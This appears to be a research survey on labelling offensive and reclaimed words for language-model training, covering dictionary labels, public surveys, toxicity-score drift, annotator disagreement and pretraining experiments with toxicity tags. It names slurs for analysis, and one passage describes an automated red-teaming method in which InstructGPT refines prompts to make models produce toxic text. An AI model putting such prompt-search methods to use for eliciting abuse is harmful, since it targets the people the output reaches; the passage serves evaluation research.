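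Nunberg's essay seems to concede too much by crediting the *Random House Dictionary* of 1967 with the first offensiveness label on *redskin*. *Webster's Third* had one six years earlier, and the label "often contemptuous" goes back to 1898. These earlier dates strengthen his case, since they show that lexicographers had noticed the contempt long before the football team existed. Philosophers and linguists, though, had very little theoretical interest in slurs before the culture wars of the 1980s, according to Nunberg's *The Social Life of Slurs* (2016).

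### More warnings, and some revivals

Warnings have become more common since then. Norri reports that his earlier research found more notes about offensiveness in online dictionaries than in their latest printed editions. Changing attitudes are one likely cause. But editors can update a website at any time and have far more room on it, so some of the new notes may be warnings they would have printed earlier if they had had space.

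Oxford Languages is reviewing political vocabulary and has further projects on sex and gender. For the political review, its lexicographers monitor a corpus for newly sensitive words. After a review, they may change definitions, example sentences, synonyms and etymologies as well as labels. A developer who copied only the new labels could attach them to senses that the editors had redefined.

Words can also lose a label that once fitted. Osselton classified *wireless*, meaning a radio, as obsolescent in the 1990s, but computer networks then brought the word back. Norri gives *frigate* and *corvette* as earlier cases. Both once meant small fighting ships of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and both returned in the Second World War with new meanings. The old sense did not return in any of the three cases, so an editor who had labelled the sense would have little to correct, while a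 tag on every occurrence of *wireless* would now be wrong most of the time.

*Asian* is a more troublesome case because its meaning hardly changed, so labelling by sense would not have helped. According to a 1970 account that Norri cites, dictionaries treated it as archaic until it replaced *Asiatic* as the more acceptable term in British official language. New words are unstable too. Of 3,565 words that entered English between 1944 and 1976, only 1,515 were in either of two American dictionaries from the late 1980s.

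### What repeated surveys show

Editors revise entries at irregular intervals, so the date of a new label is a poor guide to when attitudes changed. Broadcasting regulators have better evidence, because they ask the public about offensive words every few years.

The clearest figures are from New Zealand, where the Broadcasting Standards Authority began surveying views on offensive language in 1999. For the latest survey, 1,501 adults rated 31 terms in September 2025. The Authority's *Public views on offensive language harden, racial slurs least accepted* reports that 70% found the most notorious slur for Black people totally unacceptable in broadcasting, up from 65% in 2021. The figure rose from 57% to 66% for the strongest word for female genitals, and from 46% to 53% for a blasphemy that combines *Jesus Christ* with a swear word. More than half of the 26 terms rated in both years had become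 less acceptable.

Each survey has a margin of error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so the margin for a difference between two of them is about 3.5 points. All three rises are larger than that.

In 1999 the word *bugger* in a television advertisement for a pickup truck caused national outrage, but it has long since ceased to be among the most offensive words. *Language That May Offend in Broadcasting* (2018) found that blasphemy had also become significantly more acceptable between 2013 and 2018, and it became more acceptable still by 2021, before this longer trend reversed. Tolerance for racial insults, however, was already falling between 2018 and 2021, according to the Advertising Standards Authority's *Acceptability of words in broadcasting*.

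Comparisons across the whole series are less reliable. Interviewers questioned people face to face in 1999 and 2005, while the surveys for 2010 and for *What Not to Swear* (2013) were online, and people may well answer differently without an interviewer present. The list of words also changes. In 2021 the Broadcasting Standards Authority (2022) replaced eight of its 31 terms.

British surveys show a similar split between swearing and slurs. The Independent's *F word loses the shock factor* describes an early survey of 753 adults in which the main change since 1994 was that *fuck* had fallen from joint worst swear word to third. 4RFV's *Offensive Language on TV Remains an Issue* (2000) reports that the top three then barely changed between 1998 and 2000, while the slur for Black people rose from eleventh place to fifth.

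Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has continued this work with larger studies. Participants in *Public attitudes towards offensive language on TV and Radio* (2021) were more relaxed about swearing and more worried about discriminatory language, particularly about race. Participants gave much the same account in *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2026), a survey of 4,289 adults with focus groups and interviews. Part of this is people's impression of how society has changed, which is weaker evidence than a change in their own ratings. The ratings would be difficult to compare word by word, because 368 people rated all 186 words in 2021, while at least 1,000 people rated each of 183 terms in 2026.

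These changes are small enough to be fairly reassuring for anyone planning to use labels in training. A plain *offensive* label on the New Zealand words would have been as correct in 2025 as in 2021, and only a finely graded scale of severity would have needed updating. The direction of the changes is more awkward. Swear words and slurs would need opposite corrections, so a developer could not update an old set of labels by making every warning a little milder or a little stronger.

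### The same sentences, scored twice

Automatic toxicity scores have changed much faster than public opinion. Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores text for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make someone leave a discussion. Jigsaw retrains the service from time to time, so the same sentence can get different scores on different dates.

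In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured this with RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators had scored the sentences by September 2020 and split each one into a prompt and a continuation. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with the service in February 2023. The number of prompts above the usual toxicity threshold of 0.5 fell by 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676 (the paper gives the drop as 49%). Only 232 prompts moved the other way. The most toxic of four bands had 25,000 full sentences in the original collection and about 5,000 after rescoring.

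If a developer had used the 2020 scores to put a "bad" tag on every toxic prompt, nearly half of those tags would have been wrong by the service's standards less than three years later.

The change also affected research results. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models in HELM, a public comparison of language models that had been running for only about six months. Thirteen models got a different figure on the main toxicity measure and 24 changed rank, with one OpenAI model rising from 35th to 23rd place. When the researchers rescored what the models had written but kept the 2020 scores for the prompts, the models looked less toxic than when they rescored both. Mixing labels from different years in a training corpus could cause a similar error, which would be hard to spot.

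The public probably did not become so much more tolerant between 2020 and 2023. Ofcom's participants in 2021 were more worried about discriminatory language than before. According to the paper, developers often retrain such services to correct weaknesses and biases, so many of the lower scores may be improvements. But outsiders cannot tell a corrected mistake from a changed standard. The researchers found no announcement that would explain the largest shifts, and the service's maintainers warn that scores may change without notice. Merriam-Webster's changes to *redskin* were inconsistent, but anyone can date each one, and some of the editors' reasons are still on file.

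Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the Perspective API will run until December 31, 2026, and that it will not offer direct help with moving to a replacement. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) draws lessons from the closure for researchers who relied on the service for their measurements. Old scores will remain in datasets and papers, but no one will be able to score new text with the same system for comparison.

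Pozzobon and colleagues recommend recording the date of every score. They also recommend that maintainers of continuing benchmarks keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever a new model comes out, to detect drift. Both ideas would work for dictionary labels. A developer could keep a few thousand labelled passages, look them up again in each new release of the dictionary data and count how many labels had changed.

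### Two labels for an old text

Training collections contain text from many decades, so even a perfectly up-to-date set of labels leaves a problem. In 1963 Martin Luther King used *Negro* throughout his "I Have a Dream" speech, when it was an ordinary and respectful word. Ofcom's participants in 2021 put the same word in the strongest of three categories, for words that they perceived as highly offensive. A sentence written in 1950 might therefore need two labels:

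> (written 1950; neutral then, offensive now) The college admitted its first Negro student that autumn.

The label that applied when a text was written helps a model understand the writer. Without it, the model might mistake a plain news item, or King's speech, for an insult. The label that applies today should govern what the model writes for present-day readers. A corpus with one label per word can serve only one of these purposes, and if developers label it only once, a model trained on it will treat that year's standards as current even after attitudes change.

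Tags that record only how a word was judged when the text was written can make a model use dated words too often. Suppose, as an invented example, that where a writer needs a word for Black Americans, *Negro* has a probability of 60% in text from 1950 and 0.1% in text from 2026, and that old documents make up 5% of the text tagged "neutral" in such contexts. A model writing under the neutral tag would then choose the word with a probability of 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or about 3.1%. This is roughly thirty times the rate in current writing, even though every tag was correct for its date. Adding the year to the tag would solve this, because the developer could then ask for neutral text from 2026. Labelling the old sentences by today's standards would also solve it, but the model would lose the information that the writer meant no harm.

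The older label is harder to get right, even with a dictionary from the period. The 1934 *New International* has no warning on *redskin*, but Nunberg argues that a missing warning may only show what the editors failed to notice. Applying a warning can also misrepresent a speaker's attitude. The 1898 label would do so for the Meskwaki chief Black Thunder, who addressed "red skins and white skins" alike at a treaty conference after the War of 1812, according to a published translation. In a 2005 paper described by Defector, the Smithsonian linguist Ives Goddard traced *redskin* to phrases that Native Americans themselves used for differences in skin colour.

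When the evidence is that thin, the safest tag for an old text probably gives its date, today's label, and "not stated" for the label at the time. The model would then have to infer the writer's attitude from the surrounding text. That should work reasonably well for a respectful speech, but less well for a newspaper whose writers used a slur so casually that nothing around it looks hostile.

Current labels can be replaced easily if the corpus links each word to a dictionary sense instead of storing the label itself. A developer can then update every occurrence by changing one entry in a table. A model already trained on the old labels would still need further training, and how soon depends on the words. The *Collegiate* kept the same warning on *redskin* for twenty years, but objections to misogynistic terms in New Zealand rose sharply in only four years.

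## Studies of readers, raters and classifiers

Lexicographers add usage labels hoping to change how readers use a word. Vrbinc, Šipka and Vrbinc (2020), in *Normative Labels in Two Lexicographic Traditions*, tested this on 105 students in Slovenia, where dictionaries traditionally prescribe correct usage, and 112 in the United States, where they mostly describe how people write and speak. The students saw eight labels without any words attached and rated, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"), how often words with each label belong in standard language, such as television news and court decisions.

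| Label | Slovene average | American average |
|---|---|---|
| expressive | 3.12 | 3.85 |
| ironic | 3.10 | 3.45 |
| colloquial | 3.03 | 3.34 |
| dialectal | 2.39 | 3.19 |
| facetious | 2.79 | 2.92 |
| vulgar | 1.97 | 2.83 |
| obsolete | 2.61 | 2.70 |
| incorrect | 2.37 | 2.65 |

The Slovene students placed *vulgar* at "rarely", but the Americans placed it just below "sometimes". The Americans also disagreed with each other more about *vulgar* and *incorrect* than about the other six labels. The standard deviations for these two were above 1.4 on a five-point scale, which means many of the Americans must have answered "always" or "never".

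The students then rated eight words in their own language, half of them with a label. They rated the labelled words less acceptable in standard language, at 3.04 against 3.67 in the United States and 2.58 against 2.94 in Slovenia. But no word appeared both with and without its label, so some of the difference may come from the words themselves. *Prick*, which had the label *slang*, would probably have scored below *hang out* even without it. *Knocked-up* had no label but scored 3.04, almost the same as *bamboozle* with the label *informal*. A better test would have shown each word with its label to half the students and without it to the rest.

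Both groups rated the usefulness of labels at about 4 out of 5, but rated their own attention to them at only a little over 3. Inattention is less of a worry for a model, which processes every token of its training text, including the tags. A model also learns what a tag means from the text that follows it, regardless of what readers think *vulgar* means. It matters much more that the tags are on the right text.

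### Four kinds of slur use

Insults are hard to tag because people also quote them, discuss them and use them among friends. Kurrek, Saleem and Ruths (2020) had human raters sort about 39,800 Reddit comments containing slurs into four categories in *Towards a Comprehensive Taxonomy and Large-Scale Annotated Corpus for Online Slur Usage*. The examples in this table are invented and use *limey*, the mild insult for the British on which the dictionaries split three to three.

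| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Derogatory | Typical limey, moaning about the weather again. |
| Appropriative (reclaimed) | Calling all Brooklyn limeys: kettle's on at my place! |
| Neither derogatory nor reclaimed | My grandfather hated it when the other sailors called him a limey. |
| Homonym | This sauce is too limey for me. |

In a reclaimed use, members of the targeted group use a slur to express pride or solidarity. Looking up the right sense is enough to classify the sauce example, but the other three examples share one sense, so a label on the sense cannot separate them. Even the whole sentence may not be enough, since the invitation to tea is friendly from a British expatriate but could be mockery from somebody else. The taxonomy also has twelve sub-categories for finer distinctions. For example, applying a slur to oneself counts as derogatory if it is a put-down and as reclaimed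 if it expresses pride.

In *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022), raters judged 51% of the comments containing slurs to be derogatory. A program that tagged every slur as an insult would have been wrong about nearly half of these comments. The proportion on the wider web could be quite different, because Kurrek and colleagues deliberately drew on both hostile and supportive communities.

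Quotation and discussion of slurs need special care, because much of the writing that explains why a slur hurts has to mention it. Kurrek and colleagues note that developers of abuse classifiers often collect training data by keyword search. These classifiers react strongly to the keywords and frequently mark comments by victims of abuse as hateful.

Oxford uses *derogatory* for a speaker's intent and *offensive* for a word's effect. When a victim quotes a slur, the tag *derogatory* would be wrong because the victim isn't insulting anyone, but *offensive* might still be right because the word can upset a reader whatever the writer meant.

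### When one sense is both hateful and harmless

Hoeken, Zarrieß and Alaçam (2024), in *Hateful Word in Context Classification*, come closest to comparing dictionary labels with readers' reactions. They selected words for people that had at least one sense tagged *offensive* or *derogatory* in the English Wiktionary. They collected example sentences for every sense of those words, including harmless ones such as the biscuit sense of *Oreo*, which is also an ethnic insult.

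This produced 4,029 sentences for 826 terms. For each sentence, three raters from a paid pool of 48 rated the term's meaning as not hateful, weakly hateful or strongly hateful. A sentence's raters all agreed in 51% of cases, or 60% if the two hateful answers count as one. For "He's a silly bugger for losing his keys", each rater chose a different answer.

Raters sometimes agree by luck, so researchers usually correct for it. The measure here is Krippendorff's alpha:

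alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Hoeken and colleagues report 0.45 for the choice between hateful and not hateful, and 0.33 for the three-way choice. Researchers often require 0.8 to call agreement high. The harmless senses should also have made the task easier, since few people would rate a sense such as "biscuit" as hateful.

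A bigger problem for dictionary labels is that 319 of the 1,888 senses (17%) had some examples that most raters found hateful and others that most found harmless. One is *carrot cruncher*, an insult for someone from the countryside. All three raters found it harmless in a sentence where the writer was joking about themselves, but strongly hateful in one that attacked somebody else. The true share is probably higher, because the senses averaged only about two sentences each, too few to show variation in many of them.

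Hoeken and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the majority's answer. Given only the dictionary definition, the classifier built on a model of abusive language was right 78% of the time. Its accuracy was 91% for senses that raters judged consistently, but 44%, worse than chance, for senses they judged both ways. These figures imply that a little over a quarter of the sentences used senses from the second group, for which the definition alone was no help. Adding the word's context raised overall accuracy only slightly, to 80%.

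### Disagreement within communities

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether the people a slur targets agree on what counts as reclaimed use. They studied the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word (the insult for women). "IYKYK" is internet shorthand for "if you know, you know".

For each word, they selected 100 posts from X and from existing hate-speech datasets, choosing posts that a toxicity classifier had rated either very toxic or not toxic. The raters were 21 people from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities, recruited through networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI. Six to nine of them rated the posts for each word. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha.

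| Question | f-word | b-word | n-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Is the use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| What is the context, such as quotation or sarcasm? | 0.13 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| Should a moderation system report it, if the author belongs to the group? | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Should a moderation system report it, if the author does not? | 0.24 | 0.25 | −0.06 |

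Raters answered the question on reclaimed use by choosing pride, camaraderie or neither. Merging pride and camaraderie into one answer barely improved agreement. After the merge, all raters agreed on only 11% to 13% of the posts, and alpha for the n-word was still slightly below zero.

Interviews with seven of the raters suggest that much of this reflects real differences between people. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word because they saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. Others said their view of a word had changed at college or when they joined a new community. One distinguished the *-er* spelling of the n-word from the *-a* spelling because the *-er* spelling signals malice more strongly. A dictionary could capture that difference by labelling the spellings separately.

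Some of the disagreement probably comes from the study's design, though. Raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, even for posts they could not imagine as reclaimed uses. The list of contexts had no category for homonyms, although some b-word posts were about dogs and some f-word posts used the British slang for cigarettes. Raters also saw each post without its thread or the author's profile. Two raters gave opposite answers about a post mentioning "a lemonade moment" because only one connected it with Beyoncé.

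Alpha can also understate agreement. When nearly all raters give the same answer, little disagreement is expected by chance, so a few dissenters are enough to bring alpha down to zero. This may explain the −0.06 for n-word posts by outsiders, since the other results suggest that raters wanted to report most of those posts.

Chance and colleagues don't claim that 21 people with ties to AI research represent their communities. But disagreement among a few well-informed members is enough to show that a rater's identity does not determine the label.

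They also compared the raters with Google's Perspective API by measuring, for each post, the gap between its "identity attack" score and the share of raters who would report the post. For the n-word, the scores roughly matched raters' judgments when raters assumed that the author was an outsider (an average gap of 14 percentage points), but not when they assumed a Black author (42 points). No n-word post scored below 0.40. The gap was about 30 points for the f-word and 20 for the b-word on either assumption.

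### Language models as judges

A developer tagging a large corpus today would probably use a language model. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how well that works on the same 300 posts. They compared four general-purpose models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and WildChat) and four moderation systems (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), with Perspective API as a baseline. Each classified slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, and the researchers treated the community raters' majority vote as the correct answer.

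Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (which works much like alpha but compares two sets of labels), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three words. For the n-word, almost every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3.1, reached 0.04. About 59% of the posts counted as reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and Omni-Moderation did better, and only when the prompt included definitions.

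WildGuard did worst and was right 37% of the time. It flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, along with nearly all the derogatory ones. Its developers designed it to screen people's requests to chatbots, so this is a poor test of its intended job. But if it tagged every post containing a slur, the tag would add no information beyond the slur itself.

The other low scores are harder to interpret. The answers counted as correct are majority votes on a question where the raters barely agreed, so six different raters might have produced a different majority on many posts. A member of the community might also score close to zero on the n-word. A fair test would compare a model's agreement with the majority with a single rater's agreement with the rest of the panel.

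Chance and Chang also reduced the raters' answers to two categories by counting "neither" as derogatory. A post that quotes a slur to condemn it would then be "derogatory" in the answer key, although it is not in the taxonomy of Kurrek and colleagues. A model that classified such a post correctly could therefore be marked wrong.

The audit's most relevant test for dictionary labels was whether definitions help models judge as the raters did. One prompt only asked for a judgement. A longer one also defined *reclaimed* and *derogatory* and explained, much as Oxford does, that *derogatory* concerns the speaker and is not a synonym of *offensive*. With the longer prompt, GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation and Gemma 2 came closer to the raters' judgements, but Llama 3.1 and WildChat moved further away. The models also began to repeat the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever answer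 they gave.

ShieldGemma estimates the probability that a text breaks a written policy. When researchers added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is allowed, its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed uses it finds with the share of its reports that are correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation also fell for derogatory posts, by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.13 for reclaimed ones. The higher score is misleading because the added statement mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient, which raises F1 when most of the posts are reclaimed.

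The definitions may also account for less of the other gains than it seems. Unlike the shorter prompt, the longer one told the models to assume, as the raters had, that the author belonged to the group. Some models may have improved only because this instruction gave them the same task as the raters.

The models were also poor at recognising quotation and discussion. They chose from eight possible contexts, including quotation, sarcasm and discussion of the slur. With definitions, GPT-4o matched the raters' choice for 40% of the posts and Gemma 2 for 41%. WildChat matched it for 28% without the definitions and 5% with them. These models are all older and most are small, so newer ones may well do better.

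### False alarms on queer slang

False alarms are easier to measure on text that people have already judged harmless. In *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected sentences that use queer slang, covering more than 500 terms, from Reddit, podcasts, and film and television subtitles. Their public dataset has 3,405 sentences, all of which they had judged harmless. The toxicity classifier used to filter Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, flagged 7.81% of them, and HateBERT, a classifier from the ToxiGen project, flagged 31.16%.

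Dolma's classifier looks much better on these figures, but it misses most abuse. Veloso and colleagues tested four classifiers on a separate set of 395 harmful and 395 harmless sentences. The false alarms in the last column are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Classifier | Harmful sentences caught | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 29% | 6% |
| Detoxify | 55% | 13% |
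| ToxiGen RoBERTa | 55% | 12% |
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 80% | 31% |

Dolma's classifier raises few false alarms, but a developer who used it would leave 71% of the harmful sentences untagged. HateBERT would tag most of them, but also almost a third of the harmless ones.

Reclaimed slurs had the highest toxicity scores, which fits earlier results. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) used 109 sentence templates with non-derogatory uses of LGBTQ+ slurs. Detoxify's F1 score for detecting harm in these sentences was 0.25 when the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and 0.59 when the author did not.

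But the classifiers also flagged slang that contains no slur, such as *throw shade* and *drag family*. They gave high scores to *cunty*, which in queer slang is a compliment for something amazing, probably because they scored it as the ordinary insult. Dictionary data could help with such mistakes. Veloso and colleagues took many of their definitions from Wiktionary, and a tagger that had data on the complimentary sense might at least identify it.

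It would still have to pick the right sense, which is difficult when the slang includes everyday words like *mother* and *read*. Three of the researchers agreed closely on this task, with an alpha of 0.89, though on only 25 sentences. GPT-5 Mini, which they used to narrow down almost 200,000 candidate sentences, reached an F1 score of 0.78 against their judgements.

The judgement that a sentence is harmless is less certain. A single researcher labelled most of the dataset, and 33 volunteers checked about an eighth of it. On another measure that corrects for chance, their agreement with that researcher was moderate (0.66) on harm but only 0.22 on whether the author belonged to the group. The researchers also kept 121 doubtful sentences out of the public dataset, so the false alarms are on relatively clear cases, and the error rate could be higher on ordinary web text with reclaimed slurs.

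False alarms do not necessarily do proportionate harm to the trained model. Veloso and colleagues found no significant link between a term's toxicity score and how well a model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing it.

### Tagger error and human disagreement

A human or automated tagger can mislabel a text even when nearly everyone agrees on the right label, for example by tagging "smoking 20 fags" as an attack on gay men. Most false alarms on *throw shade* are also errors of this kind, which better software can remove. But when half a community calls a post "reclaimed" and the other half calls it "derogatory", there may be no right answer for software to find.

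The figures from Hoeken and colleagues give a rough idea of how much classifier error and disagreement among readers each contribute. Their classifier with context and definitions matched about 75% of individual ratings, so it contradicted 25%. A perfect classifier, one that always predicted the majority's answer, would still contradict one of the three raters in the 40% of sentences where they disagreed, which is about 13% of all ratings. On this dataset, then, about half of the conflict between tags and readers would remain even with a perfect classifier. The proportion would presumably be higher for reclaimed slurs, where people agree less.

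Some of the disagreement among human raters can also be fixed. Veloso and colleagues discussed their differences after a pilot and rewrote their guidelines, and their agreement on harm rose from 78% to 88%. A homonym category would have spared the raters in *IYKYK* some pointless choices. More context would also help. Whoever tags a pretraining corpus often has more than the raters did, such as the rest of the thread and the name of the forum. Kurrek and colleagues publish the name of the forum each comment came from.

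The most useful missing information is often the author's identity. Without it, many reclaimed uses will look the same as insults or friendly imitation by outsiders. A developer could train a program to guess whether a writer is Black or gay, but Chance and colleagues oppose this because it would support surveillance. A wrong guess would also turn a neutral tag into a claim about a stranger's identity. Even if the author's identity is known, readers will react differently from one another. As one interviewee put it, "different people are just going to have a different emotional response".

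### Recording the disagreement

The natural reply is to put the disagreement into the tag. Instead of forcing a verdict on the invitation to Brooklyn's limeys, a developer could write:

> (offensive: 2 of 6 raters) Calling all Brooklyn limeys: kettle's on at my place!

Chance and colleagues favour something like this for moderation, arguing that disagreement is information about how a community understands a word and should not be treated as error. Lexicographers already record such disagreement informally when they write "often derogatory" or "some people find this offensive". A count would preserve more of the raters' judgements than a majority vote and would stop a model from learning that a disputed use is as clear-cut as a threat.

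Small panels give unreliable counts. Suppose that half of a large community objects to a use. A random panel of six would split evenly only 31% of the time, and at least five of the six would agree 22% of the time. Narrowing the margin of error to about ten percentage points would take around 100 raters. At the pay and speed reported by Hoeken and colleagues (£9.28 an hour, and 90 minutes for 250 sentences), 100 ratings would cost about £5.60 for one use of one word. Nobody could afford that for a whole pretraining corpus, so a model would have to predict the counts, which would reintroduce tagger error.

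Predicting who will object is harder still. When Hoeken and colleagues tried to predict the ratings of people who disagreed with the majority, a classifier given only the word in its context was right 40% of the time. Adding each rater's age, gender and ethnicity raised this to 49%, still no better than a coin toss. No one can currently make such predictions reliably enough to justify a tag such as "offensive to Black readers", and the disagreement among the raters in *IYKYK* suggests that the tag would often be false.

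A crude warning label may be good enough for a model's default output. A model writing to strangers can't use a word as a member of the group it describes, and it has no information about who is reading. If a third of readers would object to a word, that is enough reason to avoid it unless somebody asks for it, and the exact share hardly matters. A warning on the dictionary sense, perhaps with the value "disputed" for words like *limey*, would handle most cases without a rating for every use.

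Understanding other people's text is harder. A model that summarises a forum thread or helps to moderate one has to tell an insult from a joke between friends, and a dictionary's warning label on a word sense doesn't help it do that. The accurate tag for many posts is "unclear". This avoids teaching the model a false answer, but the model must still work out the difference from the surrounding conversation, as it would without tags.

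## Pretraining experiments with toxicity and harm tags

Human raters and classifiers often disagree about whether a sentence is insulting, so any large set of tags will contain mistakes. Several groups have still trained language models on tags that separate acceptable text from toxic or harmful text. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to training on a dictionary's warning labels. The two experiments from 2023 are early and used models that are small by current standards. Even the newer work on harm tags used a model with only 1.7 billion parameters.

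### A tag before every sentence

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on about two million documents (3.3 billion tokens) from the Pile, a public collection of text. Their "good" and "bad" tags depended on how likely a classifier called Detoxify thought each sentence was to be toxic. An invented passage might look like this:

> (good) The match began at noon. (bad) The referee was a useless idiot. (good) Rain stopped play at three.

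The model trained on the tags and sentences together. If c₁ is the tag on the first sentence x₁, and so on, training raised this probability:

p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …) = p(c₁) × p(x₁ | c₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x₁) × p(x₂ | c₁, x₁, c₂) × …

Training on the factors for the sentences teaches the model what good and bad sentences look like in context. Training on the factors for the tags also teaches it to predict the tags. The tags should not appear in the output, so the researchers set the probability of both to zero after the opening "good" tag.

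A sentence was tagged "bad" if Detoxify gave it more than a 0.056% chance of being toxic, a threshold so low that the tag must have covered many harmless sentences as well as insults. Veloso and colleagues found that Detoxify flagged 13% of their harmless sentences, presumably at a much higher threshold. A model trained with these tags might therefore learn to avoid queer slang along with abuse.

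The researchers then had each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, and scored them with Detoxify. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary training and 0.0011 after training with tags, which is 92% lower. The tagged model's score was still falling when training ended. But Detoxify supplied both the tags and the final scores, so the tagged model may partly have learned to avoid text that Detoxify scores as toxic, whether or not people would object to it.

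The tags did little harm to the model's other abilities. The model trained with tags did slightly better than the ordinary model at predicting the last word of a passage, and slightly worse on a set of language-understanding tasks (71.4 versus 72.1). Its writing was somewhat less varied.

Filtering was the best alternative to tagging for reducing toxicity. The researchers discarded the most toxic documents and repeated the rest to keep the amount of training the same. The resulting model produced more toxic output than the tagged model and lost more of its general ability. The comparison probably favours tags a little, because the researchers tagged sentences but filtered whole documents, which also removed harmless sentences.

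They also tested adding the tags late, by training a model normally on the first 50% or 90% of the data and using tags for the rest. Neither version matched the model that had tags throughout. They ran the same test for leaks of personal information, where the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout and 0.0018 with tags only in the second half. The shortest runs were at a disadvantage, though, because adding new tags to an existing model made it worse for about the first 100 million tokens, which is a third of the training that remained after the 90% point.

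The last test was red-teaming, in which an adversary looks for prompts that make a model produce undesirable text. Another language model, InstructGPT, wrote sentence openings likely to lead to offensive text. Over ten rounds, it received the most successful openings as examples and wrote more like them. The worst prompts found for the ordinary model produced continuations with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. But the tagged model's scores were still rising after ten rounds, so a more persistent adversary would probably have raised them further.

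### Tags in plain language

Korbak's two tags were new symbols that gained meaning only through training, whereas a dictionary label such as *offensive* is an ordinary word. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) ran the closest experiment to using such labels in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split their training text into 2,000-token passages and scored each one with Perspective API. They trained some models with numeric tags, such as "toxicity: 0.1", and others with tags in words, such as "This is a non-toxic post" or an instruction to complete the text "in a respectable manner".

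Passages with a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, about 4% of the data, could get a toxic tag, and those scoring below 0.1, about 35%, could get a non-toxic tag. The researchers left all passages in between untagged. They also left some eligible passages untagged so that the models would learn to work without tags. The models had between 357 million and 8.3 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 million passages, or about 300 billion tokens.

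To measure toxicity, the researchers gave each model about 100,000 unfinished sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and generated 25 short continuations of each. The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation, for models trained on 150 million passages. In the filtered version, the researchers replaced the toxic passages with non-toxic ones.

| Parameters | Ordinary training | Filtered text | Worded tags in training only | Worded tags in training, non-toxic tag in prompt |
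|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357 million | 35% | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 37% | 31% | 34% | 14% |
| 8.3 billion | 35% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of up to 61%, is the average for its four smaller models when the prompt includes the non-toxic tag. The largest model's reduction was 69.5%.

When the prompt had no tag, toxicity fell by only 5% to 13%, less than with filtering. This suggests that labels in the training text alone do little to improve a model's default output, which fits the opening section's formula for untagged prediction. Prabhumoye and colleagues also warn that putting the toxic tag in the prompt would make the model write toxic text.

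The tags may have outperformed filtering partly because they applied a stricter standard. The filter removed only passages scoring 0.5 or more, while the non-toxic tag marked passages below 0.1. In one small model, filtering reduced toxicity by 19% at a threshold of 0.5, 31% at 0.4 and 37% at 0.35, while the worded tags reduced it by 59%. The experiment did not compare the two methods at the same standard. A filter as strict as the tag would discard about two-thirds of the data, which is a good practical reason to prefer tags.

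The experiment gives little reason to think that writing the tags in words rather than numbers helped. The average reduction was 61% with worded tags and 54% with numerical ones, but the researchers put worded tags on 90% of the eligible non-toxic passages and numerical tags on only 50%. When they raised the numerical tags to 90% in one small model, the reduction was 60%, against 59% for words. Labels in plain English could still have advantages for rarer categories, where a model might draw on what it has learned about the word *dated* elsewhere, but these tests had only two categories and plenty of examples of each.

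The numerical tags described above had only two values, 0.1 and 0.5. When the researchers used the exact score instead, such as 0.67, toxicity fell by 7%, compared with 36% for the two-value tags in the same comparison. A model probably sees too few examples of each exact score to learn what it means. This result is another argument for using a few broad labels rather than a fine scale of severity.

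One of the paper's examples shows how narrow the effect of a toxicity tag is. When prompted with an unfinished sentence about a woman's claim concerning "all African-Americans", the ordinary model added a racist stereotype. With the non-toxic tag, the claim became that those in Philadelphia "have been treated as equals when it comes to voting rights", which is not an insult but is historically doubtful.

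It is less clear that tags helped the models recognise offensive language. The researchers tested this with four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was an intentional insult, where guessing scores 50. The largest model scored 54.7 after ordinary training, 61.7 with worded tags and 61.0 with filtering, so the model that had seen almost no toxic text did about as well as the one that had seen it with labels. The smaller models all scored fairly close to guessing, so these tests provide little evidence about what a model learns about meaning from labels.

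### A less successful repeat

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated both kinds of tagging with a model of about one billion parameters. They used Perspective API to score the toxicity of its output from 0 to 100. On ToxiGen, a dataset of prompts about demographic groups, the worded tags reduced toxicity from 41 to 19. On RealToxicityPrompts, where tagging had succeeded earlier, the reduction was only from 31 to 30. Tagging also raised the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text from 2.60 to 2.73.

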